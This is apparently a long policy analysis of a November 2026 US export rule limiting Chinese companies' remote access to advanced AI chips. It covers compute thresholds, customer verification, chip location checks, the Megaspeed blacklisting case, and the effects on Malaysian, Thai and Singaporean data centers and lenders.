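BIS could have required a license for any new chip that would serve a Chinese company. That rule would have been simpler to state, and nobody would have had to count chips or decide which data centers are linked. But it would also have covered harmless small customers, such as a shop in Guangzhou that rents a chip to run a small customer service model. Turning them away would reduce the use of American technology abroad, which the government says it wants to promote.

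A threshold is also easier to enforce for the large customers that matter most. Renting 758 chips would cost about $10.6 million a year at the $14,000 per chip reported for Tencent's canceled contract. An operator normally negotiates a contract of that size and checks whether the customer can pay, so it knows much more about that customer than about someone who rents one chip for an hour with a credit card.

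For the largest Chinese companies, though, the threshold is close to a ban unless BIS grants licenses. Reuters' *Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips after US curbs* (2026) cites four people who said the three companies were moving part of their 2027 budgets for NVIDIA chips and computing services to domestic chips. This suggests that a service below the threshold could not usefully replace the clusters the companies had planned.

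A company could stay under the threshold at each data center by renting 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators, for a total of about 111 million TPP. The separate clusters would be a poor substitute for 7,000 chips in one place, because the chips in an ordinary large training run have to exchange results constantly over fast connections. If the operators provided those connections, the sites could count as linked.

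That reply is weaker for work that is easy to split among clusters. Ten separate clusters can test ten versions of a model, generate training data or answer users' requests almost as well as one large cluster. Researchers are also developing training methods that need less communication between sites. BIS could add up the computing each Chinese group rents worldwide, but it would have to collect the data itself because operators cannot see their competitors' contracts.

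Adding tenants together causes the opposite problem. Suppose 200 unrelated Chinese companies each rent four H100s in a large data center. Counted together, their 800 chips exceed the threshold, although no single customer could train a large model. Counting each customer separately would avoid this but would encourage one group to rent through several front companies. The best compromise would be to combine only customers that share a parent or are working on the same model. Operators would then have to investigate many small customers, which a threshold is partly meant to avoid.

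Hardware progress is harder to deal with. A fixed threshold that allowed 757 H100s allows only 200 Blackwell Ultras, and will allow 50 if performance per chip rises fourfold again. Smaller Chinese customers could need licenses only because operators replaced old chips with new ones. TPP overstates the change for some work. At 8 bits, Blackwell Ultra has the same dense speed as the chips in the GB200 rack, so 200 Blackwell Ultras provide only two-thirds of the threshold for a customer that trains at that precision.

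BIS could raise the threshold on a schedule, as it planned to do with some ceilings in the AI Diffusion Rule. But better training methods let developers build more capable models with the same amount of computing, so BIS may have reason to keep or even lower the threshold if it wants to limit what a Chinese company can build. If it instead wants to keep Chinese developers behind American ones, a fixed threshold becomes stricter over time because American developers' largest clusters keep growing.

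## How a data center can know whom it serves

An operator in Johor cannot compare its service with the threshold of 12 million TPP until it knows which customers are headquartered in China or have a Chinese parent. Its supplier has to answer the same question before the servers ship. Both have to rely on what customers tell them and on records that each company sees only in part, because examining the chips would not answer the question.

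### The knowledge standard

The EAR's glossary defines "knowledge" of a circumstance to include both certainty and "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence." BIS can infer this awareness from evidence that a person consciously disregarded known facts or willfully avoided learning others. BIS calls such avoidance "self-blinding." *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) gives the example of a company that tells its sales staff to discourage customers from discussing how they will use a product.

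Suppose a new operator in Johor orders 1,000 H100s from a server maker and mentions in an email that its main client, in Hangzhou, is waiting for them. The server maker's sales manager tells staff not to ask who the client is. The server maker has no proof that a Chinese company will rent the chips, but BIS could infer knowledge from the email and the manager's instruction.

The EAR set no percentage for a "high" probability. A server maker may have heard that about half of Johor's AI computing serves Chinese companies. That alone doesn't amount to knowledge about a particular operator, but it makes a failure to ask harder to defend. A server maker that asks, receives a plausible but false answer and sees no other sign of trouble is in a much better position than one that never asks.

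In its control on data centers, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) states the knowledge condition for shipments but does not repeat it when describing the operator's duty if its customers later change. If that duty has no knowledge condition, an operator could violate the rule because a reseller deceived it. BIS could still consider the deception when setting a penalty.

### What each company can see

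| Company | What it normally sees | What it normally does not see |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Orders from server makers, distributors and some large customers | Buyers further down the chain |
| Server maker | The order, the payment, the delivery address and the buyer's account of its business | Customers that log in after installation |
| Landlord | The lease, electricity use and the people who enter the building | Who uses the servers over the network |
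| Operator | Accounts, payments, logins and the number of chips each customer uses | Customers behind a reseller, and usually the content of the work |
| Reseller | Its own customers' accounts and payments | Anyone for whom those customers are acting |

Chips often pass through several companies before anyone installs them. Avellar and Grunewald describe a market in which a few major distributors, such as TD Synnex and Ingram Micro, supply many small resellers around the world. NVIDIA and the server makers are not responsible for what a reseller does later unless they know of a planned diversion. The reseller is liable under the EAR, but American investigators may need a foreign government's help to see its records.

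A second chain can form after the servers are running, for example when a reseller's customer is a consulting firm that trains a model for a company in Hangzhou. The operator's records about the reseller may be accurate and complete but not mention the Hangzhou company, which is named in the consulting firm's contract. A shell company, which has little or no business of its own, adds another name to the chain but little that anyone could check. The operator can require each customer to ask its own customers the same questions, but this works only if every company in the chain answers honestly.

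### Ownership records and warning signs

A company register shows the shareholders and directors a company has reported up to a certain date. It does not prove that the shareholders own the shares for themselves, or that nobody else controls the company by contract. Avellar and Grunewald recommend software that searches corporate filings for links to restricted companies. They consider it useful for screening buyers before a shipment but not for monitoring them afterward, because a buyer's owners can change the next week.

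A gap in the records can still have legal consequences. BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) lists 11 "red flags", including a customer whose headquarters or ultimate parent the seller cannot determine. Others concern the address, such as a home, a virtual office or a location shared with a blacklisted company. A seller that notices a red flag must investigate it before shipping, but a red flag does not prove a violation.

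Some of the warning signs are too broad to separate suspicious buyers from ordinary ones. For example, BIS tells sellers to watch for customers that received no advanced chips before October 2022. Most of Johor's AI data center industry is newer than that, so sellers would have to either investigate nearly every new operator or ignore the sign.

A more specific check is whether the data center has enough electricity for the chips it orders. BIS warns about data centers that cannot confirm that they have the power, cooling and space for them. A thousand H100s fill 125 servers, which draw up to about 1.3 megawatts before cooling. If the buyer's hall has a 200-kilowatt connection, most of the servers must be going somewhere else. But if the hall has enough electricity, this check doesn't show who its customers are.

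The guidance also recommends extra scrutiny of data centers that can run more than 10 megawatts of advanced servers. That is enough for about 7,800 H100s, ten times the threshold in the November 2026 rule. A supplier that still uses the older 10-megawatt figure could overlook many data centers whose service to Chinese companies now requires a license.

### Certifications, payments and logins

BIS advises exporters to get a signed certification that names the end user and states the location of the customer's headquarters and ultimate parent. A cloud company should also confirm that it does not provide advanced chips for training AI models on behalf of companies headquartered in China or another D:5 country. The signature proves that someone made the statement, not that it is true, but investigators can later compare the statement with the facts.

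The suggested wording also covers less than the new control. An operator that rents 2,000 H100s to a Chinese company only to run a finished chatbot could truthfully sign a statement that covers only training. Its supplier would still need a license for new chips, because the November rule also restricts access to computing power for running models. Exporters that based their forms on the 2025 guidance need to revise them.

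Payment records show which account paid, but not always who supplied the money. Login records show the network address a connection came from, which may belong to an intermediary. The rule depends on where the customer's headquarters or parent is located, and even an accurate address may not show that. An engineer who logs in from Shenzhen may work for a German manufacturer, while a ByteDance engineer may log in from Singapore. A login from China is therefore a reason to ask questions, but a login from elsewhere does not rule out a Chinese headquarters or parent.

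These records are more useful together. If a small Singapore company pays for 3,000 chips, has no products of its own and uses the chips mainly during working hours in Hangzhou, an operator has good reason to ask for the underlying contract. Each of these facts could have an innocent explanation, and the usage hours would also fit Singapore, which is in the same time zone. But the combination is hard to ignore under a standard that defines knowledge to include awareness of a high probability.

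### The 2024 proposal on foreign cloud customers

In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers. The companies would have had to verify customers' names, collect their addresses, payment details and IP addresses, and ensure that foreign resellers did the same. A separate part of the proposal would have required them to report when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with malicious cyber activity.

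The proposal relied on a 2021 executive order about cyberattacks and on Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. President Trump revoked the second order in January 2025, removing the direct basis for the reports on AI training. The 2021 order could still support the identity checks, but Commerce does not appear to have issued a final rule.

The 2023 order is a weaker precedent for identity checks by cloud companies than *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) suggests. The paper treats the order as a working precedent, but the order left the details to regulations that the department only proposed. Banks have long identified their customers, so such checks are clearly possible, but there is little evidence of how well cloud companies would identify customers who were trying to mislead them.

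Even a final rule would not have covered a Malaysian operator in Johor selling computing on its own servers, though it would have covered Oracle and resellers of Oracle's cloud. It would have required companies to identify foreign customers, but would not have forbidden them to serve Chinese ones.

### Customer checks in the January 2026 policy

BIS attached more detailed checks to its January 2026 policy on chip sales to China. Under the policy, BIS reviews applications case by case to export chips such as NVIDIA's H200, with a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory bandwidth, from the United States to users in China or Macau. The applicant must list remote users from China and certain other countries and submit the receiving company's procedures for screening customers.

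If the recipient rents out the chips, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also requires the applicant to verify that no military, intelligence or blacklisted user will have remote access to them. The applicant must also verify that the recipient will not give the weights of a model trained on the chips to a user the application did not disclose, unless BIS agrees. The condition on weights still applies after training ends, when a customer could otherwise copy the model and close its account.

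The policy requires an independent American laboratory to test the chips before each export. The laboratory checks technical claims such as processing performance and must have no financial interest in the companies involved. BIS does not require a similar outside check of the customer list. The exporter gets that list from the recipient, which may be eager to get the chips. BIS says only that it will routinely confirm relevant parts of the certifications by methods it considers appropriate.

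A customer list that is accurate on the day of the application can also go out of date quickly, because a cloud company may gain and lose customers every day. BIS's conditions address this mainly through the recipient's own screening. This approach suits a data center with a few large tenants better than one with thousands of small ones.

The same policy kept a presumption of denial for shipments of these chips outside China to companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent. An exporter that offered customer checks could therefore get case-by-case review for an H200 going to Shenzhen, but not for the same chip going to a Shenzhen company's subsidiary in Johor.

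### Inspections

An inspector who visits a data center can compare serial numbers with the exporter's records and confirm that the machines work. This can show that the servers were there that day, but it does not reveal who logs in unless the inspector also examines the operator's accounts.

Even the servers may not be what they appear to be. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 indictment in which prosecutors accuse three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, the scheme used non-working replicas with copied labels to stand in for servers that had already left. Although these are allegations, they are a good reason for inspectors to switch on the equipment as well as read the labels.

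Visits are expensive, and BIS has a small budget for the number of chips it oversees. Video inspections cost less but are easier to fake, especially with AI-generated video. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS could instead ask an owner to send a few randomly chosen chips to a nearby American embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. Data centers already replace faulty chips, so removing a few should not disrupt them much.

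Random selection makes a small sample informative. If a fraction *f* of a large group of chips has gone missing, the chance that a sample of *n* includes at least one of them is approximately:

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If 10 percent of the chips are missing, a sample of 29 has about a 95 percent chance of including a missing one. If only 1 percent are missing, the same chance requires a sample of about 299. These figures hold only if the owner cannot retrieve a missing chip or supply a convincing substitute before the deadline. An operator that has kept every chip in Johor would pass the test even if it rented all of them to ByteDance.

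### Chip location verification

A cheaper method uses the time that a signal takes to travel. A server at a known location, called a landmark, sends a message to the chip and measures how long the reply takes. The chip signs its reply with a secret cryptographic key, so that another device cannot easily answer in its place. At the speed of light in optical fiber, and with the signal going both ways, the reply time gives a maximum distance:

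maximum distance in kilometers = 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds

Suppose a landmark in Singapore receives a chip's reply after two milliseconds. The chip must be within 200 kilometers, so it could be in Johor but not in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometers away. A reply from Shenzhen would take at least 26 milliseconds. A slow reply is much weaker evidence of location, because congestion or an indirect route could have delayed a signal from Johor. One landmark also cannot distinguish Johor from Singapore, so the method needs several.

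Avellar and Grunewald estimate that developing the chip software would cost less than $1 million and that a network of landmarks would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Researchers have built a basic version for the H100, and NVIDIA has confirmed that it is developing the technology, reportedly for Blackwell chips first. The method doesn't work while a chip is in a box or a warehouse. A capable adversary could also interfere with the network or the landmarks, although a dense network of landmarks makes this harder.

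Location verification shows where a chip is but not who uses it, which is the larger limitation for cloud computing. A chip in Johor sends the same response whether the tenant is a Malaysian hospital or ByteDance. The method could help enforce the five-country requirement by revealing that a server had left Malaysia. For the control on remote access, it can at most confirm which data center a chip belongs to, which is useful when an operator counts the chips at each site.

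Congress has concentrated on location verification. The Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill, would make the Commerce Department require it for exported advanced AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously in March 2026. As of December 3, lawmakers were also considering stricter chip controls in the annual defense bill and seeking President Trump's approval to move ahead, according to the Washington Sun. A location requirement in either bill would mainly address smuggling, but operators would still have to identify their tenants by other means.

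### Watching the work without reading it

For billing and maintenance, operators already record the type and number of chips each customer uses, the hours of use, the electricity consumed and the amount of network traffic. Ansari rates this as monitoring that companies could use immediately, although each company sees only its own data centers.

Software can also use these measurements to guess what kind of work a customer is doing. Ansari cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten types of model. They did so under cooperative conditions, and nobody has systematically tested them against customers who disguise their work.

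Even a classifier that is 95 percent accurate can produce many false alarms. Suppose an operator runs 2,000 jobs, of which 100 are AI training, and the classifier is wrong 5 percent of the time about both kinds. It flags 95 of the training jobs but also 95 of the other 1,900, so half of its alarms are false. The operator could use these flags to decide which jobs to examine more closely, but it would be hard to justify cutting off a customer because of one.

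The classifiers also only distinguish AI training from other computing, which is not enough to apply the exemption for recommender systems. To apply it, an operator would probably need to see the customer's software or data.

Inspecting customers' computing jobs to verify whom a data center serves conflicts with confidentiality. A customer's code and model weights may be its most valuable trade secrets, and its data may include legally protected medical or financial records. Many operators promise not to look at such material. Some chips, including the H100, can keep data encrypted during processing so that the operator cannot read it. If Oracle inspected every job in Johor, it could lose customers that have nothing to do with China, including some that chose its cloud for security.

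Most of the November rule can be enforced without such inspections. To apply the threshold, an operator has to know where each customer is headquartered, who its parent company is, and how many chips it can use. Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim in which cloud companies track customers' chip-hours and set warnings at fractions of a limit, without looking at data or code. An operator could do the same with aggregate TPP. For example, it might review a Chinese customer's contract at 6 million TPP and require approval from its own lawyers at 10 million.

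An outside auditor could make these counts more credible. Avellar and Grunewald propose audits of the computing capacity that cloud companies provide to their customers, and suggest that BIS accredit private auditors, which it does not do now. An auditor could compare the number of chips in a data center with the number assigned to customer accounts. If the data center contains 5,000 chips and only 3,000 are assigned to accounts, the operator would have to say who uses the rest. The auditor would see commercially sensitive contracts, but not the customers' models.

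The conflict is harder to avoid when a Chinese tenant claims the recommender exemption or when there are signs of military use. An operator could let an independent specialist inspect the tenant's software and report only whether the exemption applies. ByteDance might accept this for a cluster that runs only recommendations, but it would have more reason to object if the cluster also held its newest language model.

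Operators may also worry that looking more closely will give them knowledge that creates legal duties. The rule against self-blinding limits what they can gain by avoiding that knowledge. An operator that has long promised all its customers not to read their data has a good explanation for not knowing what a model does, but one that stops keeping billing records for its largest Chinese tenant has no good explanation for what it doesn't know.

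### Megaspeed's owners and managers

Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company that U.S. officials suspect of passing on NVIDIA chips, shows how hard some of these checks are in practice. It was incorporated in Singapore in September 2015 as 7Road International. According to Liang (2026), in *Megaspeed on US blacklist*, the company changed its name in March 2023 and its ownership passed to Huang Le Limited. That November, a newly incorporated Singapore company, Swiftdata, became the sole owner. Bloomberg described Megaspeed as a spinoff of a Chinese gaming business.

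An executive better known as Alice Huang is also named Huang Le. She was Megaspeed's director and managing director from March to November 2023, and the company says she left on August 30, 2025. Singapore's company register lists Tan Yong Pong, a Singaporean, as the only director of both Megaspeed and Swiftdata.

In mid-2025, a supplier that checked only the directors listed in the register would have missed the person in charge of Megaspeed. Huang's directorship had ended more than a year earlier, but the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) say that American agents interviewed her as Megaspeed's chief executive in June 2025. Both accounts can be correct, because a chief executive need not be a director.

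Megaspeed also showed some of the warning signs that BIS published in May 2025. It was little known before October 2022 and became a very large buyer afterward. Its affiliates imported at least $4.6 billion of NVIDIA hardware between 2023 and November 2025, according to Bloomberg, which called it the largest buyer of NVIDIA chips in Southeast Asia. At the price implied by ByteDance's planned cluster at Aolani Cloud, $4.6 billion would buy about 66,000 Blackwell chips, with a combined computing power roughly 200 times the threshold in the November rule.

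In November 2026, reporters from The Straits Times found an interior design firm at Swiftdata's registered address. Swiftdata had moved its registration there only that April, so no one selling servers to the group in 2024 could have discovered this. Rapid growth and a new parent company were visible much earlier, but many legitimate AI companies had both at the time.

### The reported work for Alibaba

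Tan (2026), in *Malaysia to warn data centres over US-blacklisted firms*, cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix, a Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed, operated NVIDIA chips for Alibaba in a Johor data center belonging to the Malaysian group YTL. Liang adds that Apex Enterprise Solutions, an Alibaba-owned Singapore company, had a financial arrangement with Speedmatrix, allegedly to buy NVIDIA servers.

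Even if both reports are accurate, they do not establish a violation. At the time, an operator without a Chinese parent could generally rent chips to Alibaba for ordinary commercial work. As with ByteDance's plan at Aolani Cloud, the case would be different if Speedmatrix held the servers on its customer's behalf. It would also be different if someone moved the chips to China without a license.

Each possibility calls for different evidence. Serial numbers and location checks could show whether the chips stayed in Johor. The financing contract could help show whether Speedmatrix was renting out its own servers or holding them for Alibaba. Emails between the buyer and its suppliers could show what the suppliers knew. If YTL supplied only space and power, it would have seen a Malaysian tenant and a large electricity bill, and might not have known about Alibaba.

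Alibaba says that Apex "never diverted" restricted chips, according to *US blacklists Alibaba’s Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties* (Stanciuc, 2026). Alibaba is denying the most serious allegation, but its statement doesn't rule out that it rented or financed chips that stayed in Malaysia.

### The investigations and the blacklisting

The Department of Commerce opened its investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity, according to the departments' joint statement of November 16, 2026. In May 2025 it asked NVIDIA for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. That June, NVIDIA put the company on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents and Singaporean law enforcement officials inspected Megaspeed in person. The Department of Justice then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

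The statement does not disclose what the agents found, and its pledge to pursue any criminal conduct "that may have occurred" leaves open whether there was any. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) adds that Commerce paused its own inquiry at the Justice Department's request and that nobody had reported charges against Megaspeed or NVIDIA by November 11. The pause is consistent with the official account, since agencies often defer to a criminal investigation. Singapore is also investigating.

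The case became a political problem for BIS in the weeks before the new rule. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* suggested that the rule could help the department answer its critics. The Information also alleged that ties between Alice Huang and NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had enabled more than $7 billion of chip sales to China. No court or agency has publicly confirmed that figure. Megaspeed announced on November 12 that it had hired an American law firm to review its compliance and inventory its chips.

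On November 23, BIS filed a rule adding Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List.

| Company | Country given by BIS | Reported connection |
|---|---|---|
| Megaspeed International Pte. Ltd. | Singapore | Main company under investigation |
| Swiftdata Pte. Ltd. | Singapore | Megaspeed's parent |
| Apex Enterprise Solutions (Singapore) | Singapore | Alibaba company with a financial arrangement with Speedmatrix |
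| Speedmatrix Sdn Bhd | Malaysia | Megaspeed subsidiary said to have run chips for Alibaba |
| MSFusion Sdn Bhd | Malaysia | Megaspeed subsidiary |
| PT Megaspeed International | Malaysia | Megaspeed subsidiary; Indonesian, according to Tan |
| Megaspeed (Thailand) Co., Ltd. | Thailand | Megaspeed subsidiary |

BIS based the listings on a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diverting advanced chips. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that the rule does not state that a diversion occurred. A committee of officials from several departments makes these decisions and does not need the proof a criminal court would require. BIS had also warned in its 2025 guidance that it could list foreign companies even without an EAR violation. The listing is therefore an official finding of risk, while the claim that Megaspeed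 sent chips to China remains an allegation.

The listing makes a supplier's work easier because an exporter can compare names with a public list instead of working out who controls a company. Anyone sending the seven companies an item subject to the EAR now needs a license, which BIS reviews with a presumption of denial. Listing also makes enforcement easier. CSIS's *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (2026), an analysis from a Washington think tank, attributes six of the year's first seven export enforcement actions to Entity List violations.

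But the list helps only if it names the right companies. CSIS observes that buying networks keep shifting to new intermediaries, and BIS had added no one to the list between October 2025 and CSIS's analysis. While the 50 percent rule is suspended, a new Megaspeed subsidiary would not automatically come under the restrictions. A supplier that checked only the new company's name would find no match on the list, though the link to Megaspeed would be a clear warning sign if the supplier recognized it.

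## Effects on host countries, cloud companies and Chinese developers

As of December 5, 2026, the November rule has been in force for 16 days. Few license applicants could expect an answer in that time, and no company has reported a full quarter under the rule. The evidence so far is a few market prices, accounts from bankers and brokers, and many forecasts.

Some of the strongest reactions came before BIS published the rule. In the first half of November, Oracle's cancellation of its Tencent contract became public, the Megaspeed case grew into a scandal, and Jensen Huang resigned as NVIDIA's chief executive. Teoh (2026), in *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*, reported on November 13 that Malaysia was already bracing for controls on remote computing. The rule therefore cannot explain all of that month's falls in prices and lending.

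### Prices, shipments and shares

The best measurement so far is the rental price of NVIDIA's B300, a Blackwell Ultra chip. Stan (2026), in *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers*, cites an index from Liquid Compute, a New York startup that is building an exchange for AI computing. The hourly price fell 7 percent, from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19 on November 24. It was still 58 percent higher than a year earlier, when it was $4.55.

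Liquid Compute's chief executive, Ronit Jain, said that Asian GPU clouds with Chinese customers had spare capacity and were trying to sell it in the United States and Western Europe. He named no buyers or sellers, and his company benefits if operators look for a broker. The falling price is consistent with his account, but more than half of the period measured came before the rule was announced.

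New chips became harder to get at the same time. The Taiwanese newspaper China Times, which Stan also cites, reported waits of 26 to 40 weeks for new B300 orders. Compliance checks can cause such waits, although long waits usually suggest strong demand. Thailand Business News' *Washington Chip Curbs Freeze Global Server Shipments* (2026) reports that NVIDIA told its server suppliers and manufacturing partners to halt shipments immediately while it adapted to the tighter rules. Spare capacity and long waits can occur together because a license requirement can stop Chinese customers from renting installed chips and also delay new deliveries.

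Share prices fell within a day. EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026) reports that MN Holdings, a Malaysian company with data center business, fell as much as 19.35 percent during trading on November 17. YTL Power had already lost RM5.5 billion, an eighth of its market value, in the week of November 10, as investors worried about its exposure to Megaspeed. YTL Power's parent group owns the Johor site where Megaspeed's subsidiary reportedly ran chips for Alibaba.

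### Financing and construction in Malaysia

Banking executives told Teoh that lenders had stopped about half of all financing deals for upcoming data center projects in Malaysia. They expected delays of up to six months, until the U.S. government clarified its plans. Only a month earlier, seven banks had doubled DayOne's financing in Johor. One executive said that developers still saw more demand than supply, but that this did not help a project that could not import chips. The executive also said that no lender would finance a company under U.S. investigation.

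BIS published the rule a few days later. Lenders now know which shipments need a license but not how often BIS will grant one, so publication alone gives them little reason to restart the deals. Samuel Tan, who runs Olive Tree Property Consultants, told Mustaffa that investors had become more selective but had not left Johor. He expected trouble for projects that depend heavily on Chinese customers or have no clear way to comply.

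The most pessimistic forecast comes from the anonymous Shanghai-based source who had managed a Malaysian project. He said that up to half of the capacity companies have signed for in Southeast Asia "may not happen" because of the rule. He also said that operators had reserved about half of their future electricity for Chinese clients, so his estimate seems to assume that nearly all of those clients leave and nobody replaces them.

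He also explained that operators reserve more power than they are sure to use, because the possible profit can exceed the penalty for leaving it unused. Some of this capacity was therefore speculative from the start. Developers might have dropped part of it even without a new rule, so a count of canceled projects in 2027 would overstate the rule's effect.

The amount of existing capacity at risk depends on who the tenants are, and operators in Malaysia do not have to disclose this. People in the industry told Teoh that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts serves the Chinese market. Based on known owners and tenants, Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, estimates that 32 percent of live capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia is linked to China. The figure would rise to 63 percent if every unknown tenant were Chinese. For Malaysia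 and Thailand, she puts the share above 45 percent.

The two Malaysian estimates roughly agree, but they count different things. The economist Garcia Herrero includes sites with Chinese-linked owners, who may rent to American tenants. Neither estimate separates AI chips from ordinary servers, which the rule does not cover.

Lenders seem less exposed than owners. Garcia Herrero counts $48 billion of syndicated loans (loans that several banks share) for data centers in the region since 2023. Southeast Asian banks supplied 31 percent (about $15 billion), European banks 19 percent and Chinese banks 12 percent. She could identify only $3.6 billion in projects that get more than 80 percent of their revenue from Chinese-linked business, though she warns that the data are scarce. Chinese banks may carry more risk from lending directly to ByteDance. Fifteen of them reportedly pledged $18.9 billion,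 or 64 percent, of a loan to the company for data centers in Southeast Asia.

Some sites are much less exposed. Industry sources told Mustaffa that Malaysia also hosts cloud services for social media and online shopping, and that exposure varies with a data center's existing clients and range of services. A hall of ordinary servers needs no license under the chip rules, even if every tenant is Chinese. Sites whose AI chips were already running on November 19 for Malaysian customers, or others the rules don't cover, are more exposed. They can keep operating, but a non-American operator needs a license to expand. The most exposed sites are unfinished halls that a developer planned around one large Chinese tenant. They have neither the chips nor another customer, and their loans may depend on that tenant's contract.

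### Malaysia's response

Malaysia has not opposed the rule. Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on November 18 that operators should comply, according to the news site AsiaOne. The government gave the same instruction to 117 approved data center projects. After BIS blacklisted Megaspeed and six related companies, the trade ministry had the Malaysian Investment Development Authority tell operators not to host them, lease them space or provide them services.

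This notice covers more than the U.S. Entity List, which requires a license to supply a listed company with items subject to the EAR. An empty data hall in Johor is not subject to the EAR, so a landlord could have leased one to Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, without an American license, as long as the landlord supplied no controlled equipment and did not service unlawfully exported chips. But Malaysia asked landlords not to do so. Mustaffa quotes the ministry as saying that Malaysia "will not allow itself to be used as a channel to circumvent export controls."

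Malaysia's own laws are less strict. It requires no license to import AI chips, only a permit, introduced in July 2025, to export American ones. In November its trade ministry began checking with customs officials whether anyone had re-exported chips and, if so, whether they had done so lawfully.

Malaysia's government is considering a law that would let it monitor data centers and their use of advanced chips, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026), which carries a Reuters report from November 12. The law would require companies planning new sites to disclose the operator, the location and the number of GPUs.

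Such a register would help officials notice if 5,000 chips entered Malaysia and only 3,000 reached the declared site. It would not identify tenants unless the government added them to the list. Johari also seems to have been thinking of smuggling. He wanted to make sure restricted chips came to Malaysia for domestic use and not for re-export, and he said he could not see which law would apply if Speedmatrix had bought GPUs for its own use in data centers. A chip that ByteDance rents in Johor stays in Malaysia, so it would pass Johari's test but could still need a license under the American rule.

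### Thailand and Singapore

Thai officials have mostly played down the rule. Chayawadee Chai-anant, an assistant governor of the central bank, expected limited effects if Thai businesses could meet American requirements and explain their investments, according to Reuters' *Thai central bank sees limited impact from US AI chip curbs* (2026). She said the rule could affect future data center investment and that the bank would speak to companies before making a fuller assessment.

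The Commerce Ministry stressed that the rule requires case-by-case licenses and is not a ban. It also said that only 0.7 percent of Thailand's chip imports come from the United States, the Thai business newspaper bangkokbiznews reported on November 18, 2026. This figure is a poor measure of Thailand's exposure, because most advanced American-designed chips are made in Taiwan, and servers shipped from there do not count as American imports but are still subject to the EAR. Total chip imports also include the cheap chips in cars and appliances. The ministry itself was worried enough about data centers to seek talks with Washington on the criteria and exemptions.

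The next day in bangkokbiznews, Thailand's Board of Investment made the better argument that the country's main digital investors are American companies with established reporting standards. Those companies can bring in chips without a license under the five-country requirement. But the board described only investors, while Garcia Herrero's estimate of more than 45 percent also takes tenants into account. An American company in Bangkok needs the same license as anyone else to supply a Chinese customer above the threshold.

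The Thailand Development Research Institute, a policy research group, was more worried than the government. It warned in bangkokbiznews on December 4 that the rule would disrupt projects worth 750 billion baht (more than US$20 billion). That figure is the value of the projects, not a forecast of losses. The institute sorted the projects into three risk groups by how much they depend on the technology and how close they are to Chinese companies.

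Thailand had also begun to tighten its own supervision before the American rule. *Anutin Orders Rules to Stop Foreign Data Center Abuse* (Chaiyaporn, 2026) reported in September that Prime Minister Anutin Charnvirakul had ordered new rules for foreign operators.

Teoh reports that Singaporean authorities complained on November 12 that they had "received limited information or assistance" from American counterparts in a 2025 investigation of Megaspeed and other companies. The two governments did cooperate to some degree, since American agents and Singaporean officials had inspected Megaspeed that June. Singapore has less room than Johor for new data centers, so much of its exposure is probably financial. Garcia Herrero writes that Singaporean and Malaysian banks are likely to suffer most among Southeast Asian lenders.

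### Local operators and hyperscalers

The exclusion for American companies helps them mainly when someone needs new chips. Suppose ByteDance gives up a hall it rents in Johor. A Malaysian GPU cloud that took it over would need a license for each shipment of NVIDIA servers, while Microsoft could fill it without licenses as long as someone filed the reports. The landlord would have good reason to prefer Microsoft.

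Many data halls in Southeast Asia could change hands this way. According to Garcia Herrero, companies built only 16 percent of the region's data center capacity for their own use, compared with 48 percent in the United States. Landlords own the rest of Southeast Asia's capacity, so American cloud companies could expand there quickly without building anything.

But hyperscalers taking over such space would not also gain the Chinese demand. Microsoft, too, would need a license to supply ByteDance on that scale, so it would want the hall only if it had other customers for it. Garcia Herrero lists hyperscalers taking over such space among the signs to watch for. So far, the claim that business is moving to them rests on forecasts such as the one from the Thai industry source in The Nation Thailand.

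Local GPU clouds are also in a stronger position this winter than that forecast implies. They can rent the chips they already have to any American or European customer. If Jain is right that many are trying to do so, they are now competing with the hyperscalers for those customers, possibly at lower prices. Their position will weaken as the chips age, because the clouds need licenses to replace them. Meanwhile, they have to pay for customer checks and may leave some chips idle, and the Thai source expects both to reduce returns.

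Operators with Chinese owners have fewer options because they do not qualify for the exclusion and their main tenants are the companies the rule covers. Garcia Herrero counts Bridge Data Centres and DayOne as the two largest Chinese-linked operators, mainly because of ByteDance, with 35 percent of the capacity of the region's ten biggest operators. Because they rent out space, they could recover by finding American tenants. A Chinese cloud company that sells computing under its own name in Bangkok would find that harder, and the Thai source expects some of these companies to switch to Chinese chips.

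American private equity firms own four of the ten largest operators and, according to Garcia Herrero, are considering selling all of them. The rule could affect who buys them. If an American firm counts as an operator's ultimate parent, the operator can use the exclusion for its own servers, but it would lose that right if a Japanese or Singaporean firm bought it. The loss would matter little to an operator that only rents out space, because it buys no chips.

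Teoh reports that NVIDIA already requires its cloud partners to collect some information about their customers and to limit Chinese business to 49 percent of their services. Under that limit, a partner with 10 megawatts of H100 servers could give Chinese customers 4.9 megawatts, nearly five times what the new BIS rule allows without a license.

### What Oracle stands to lose

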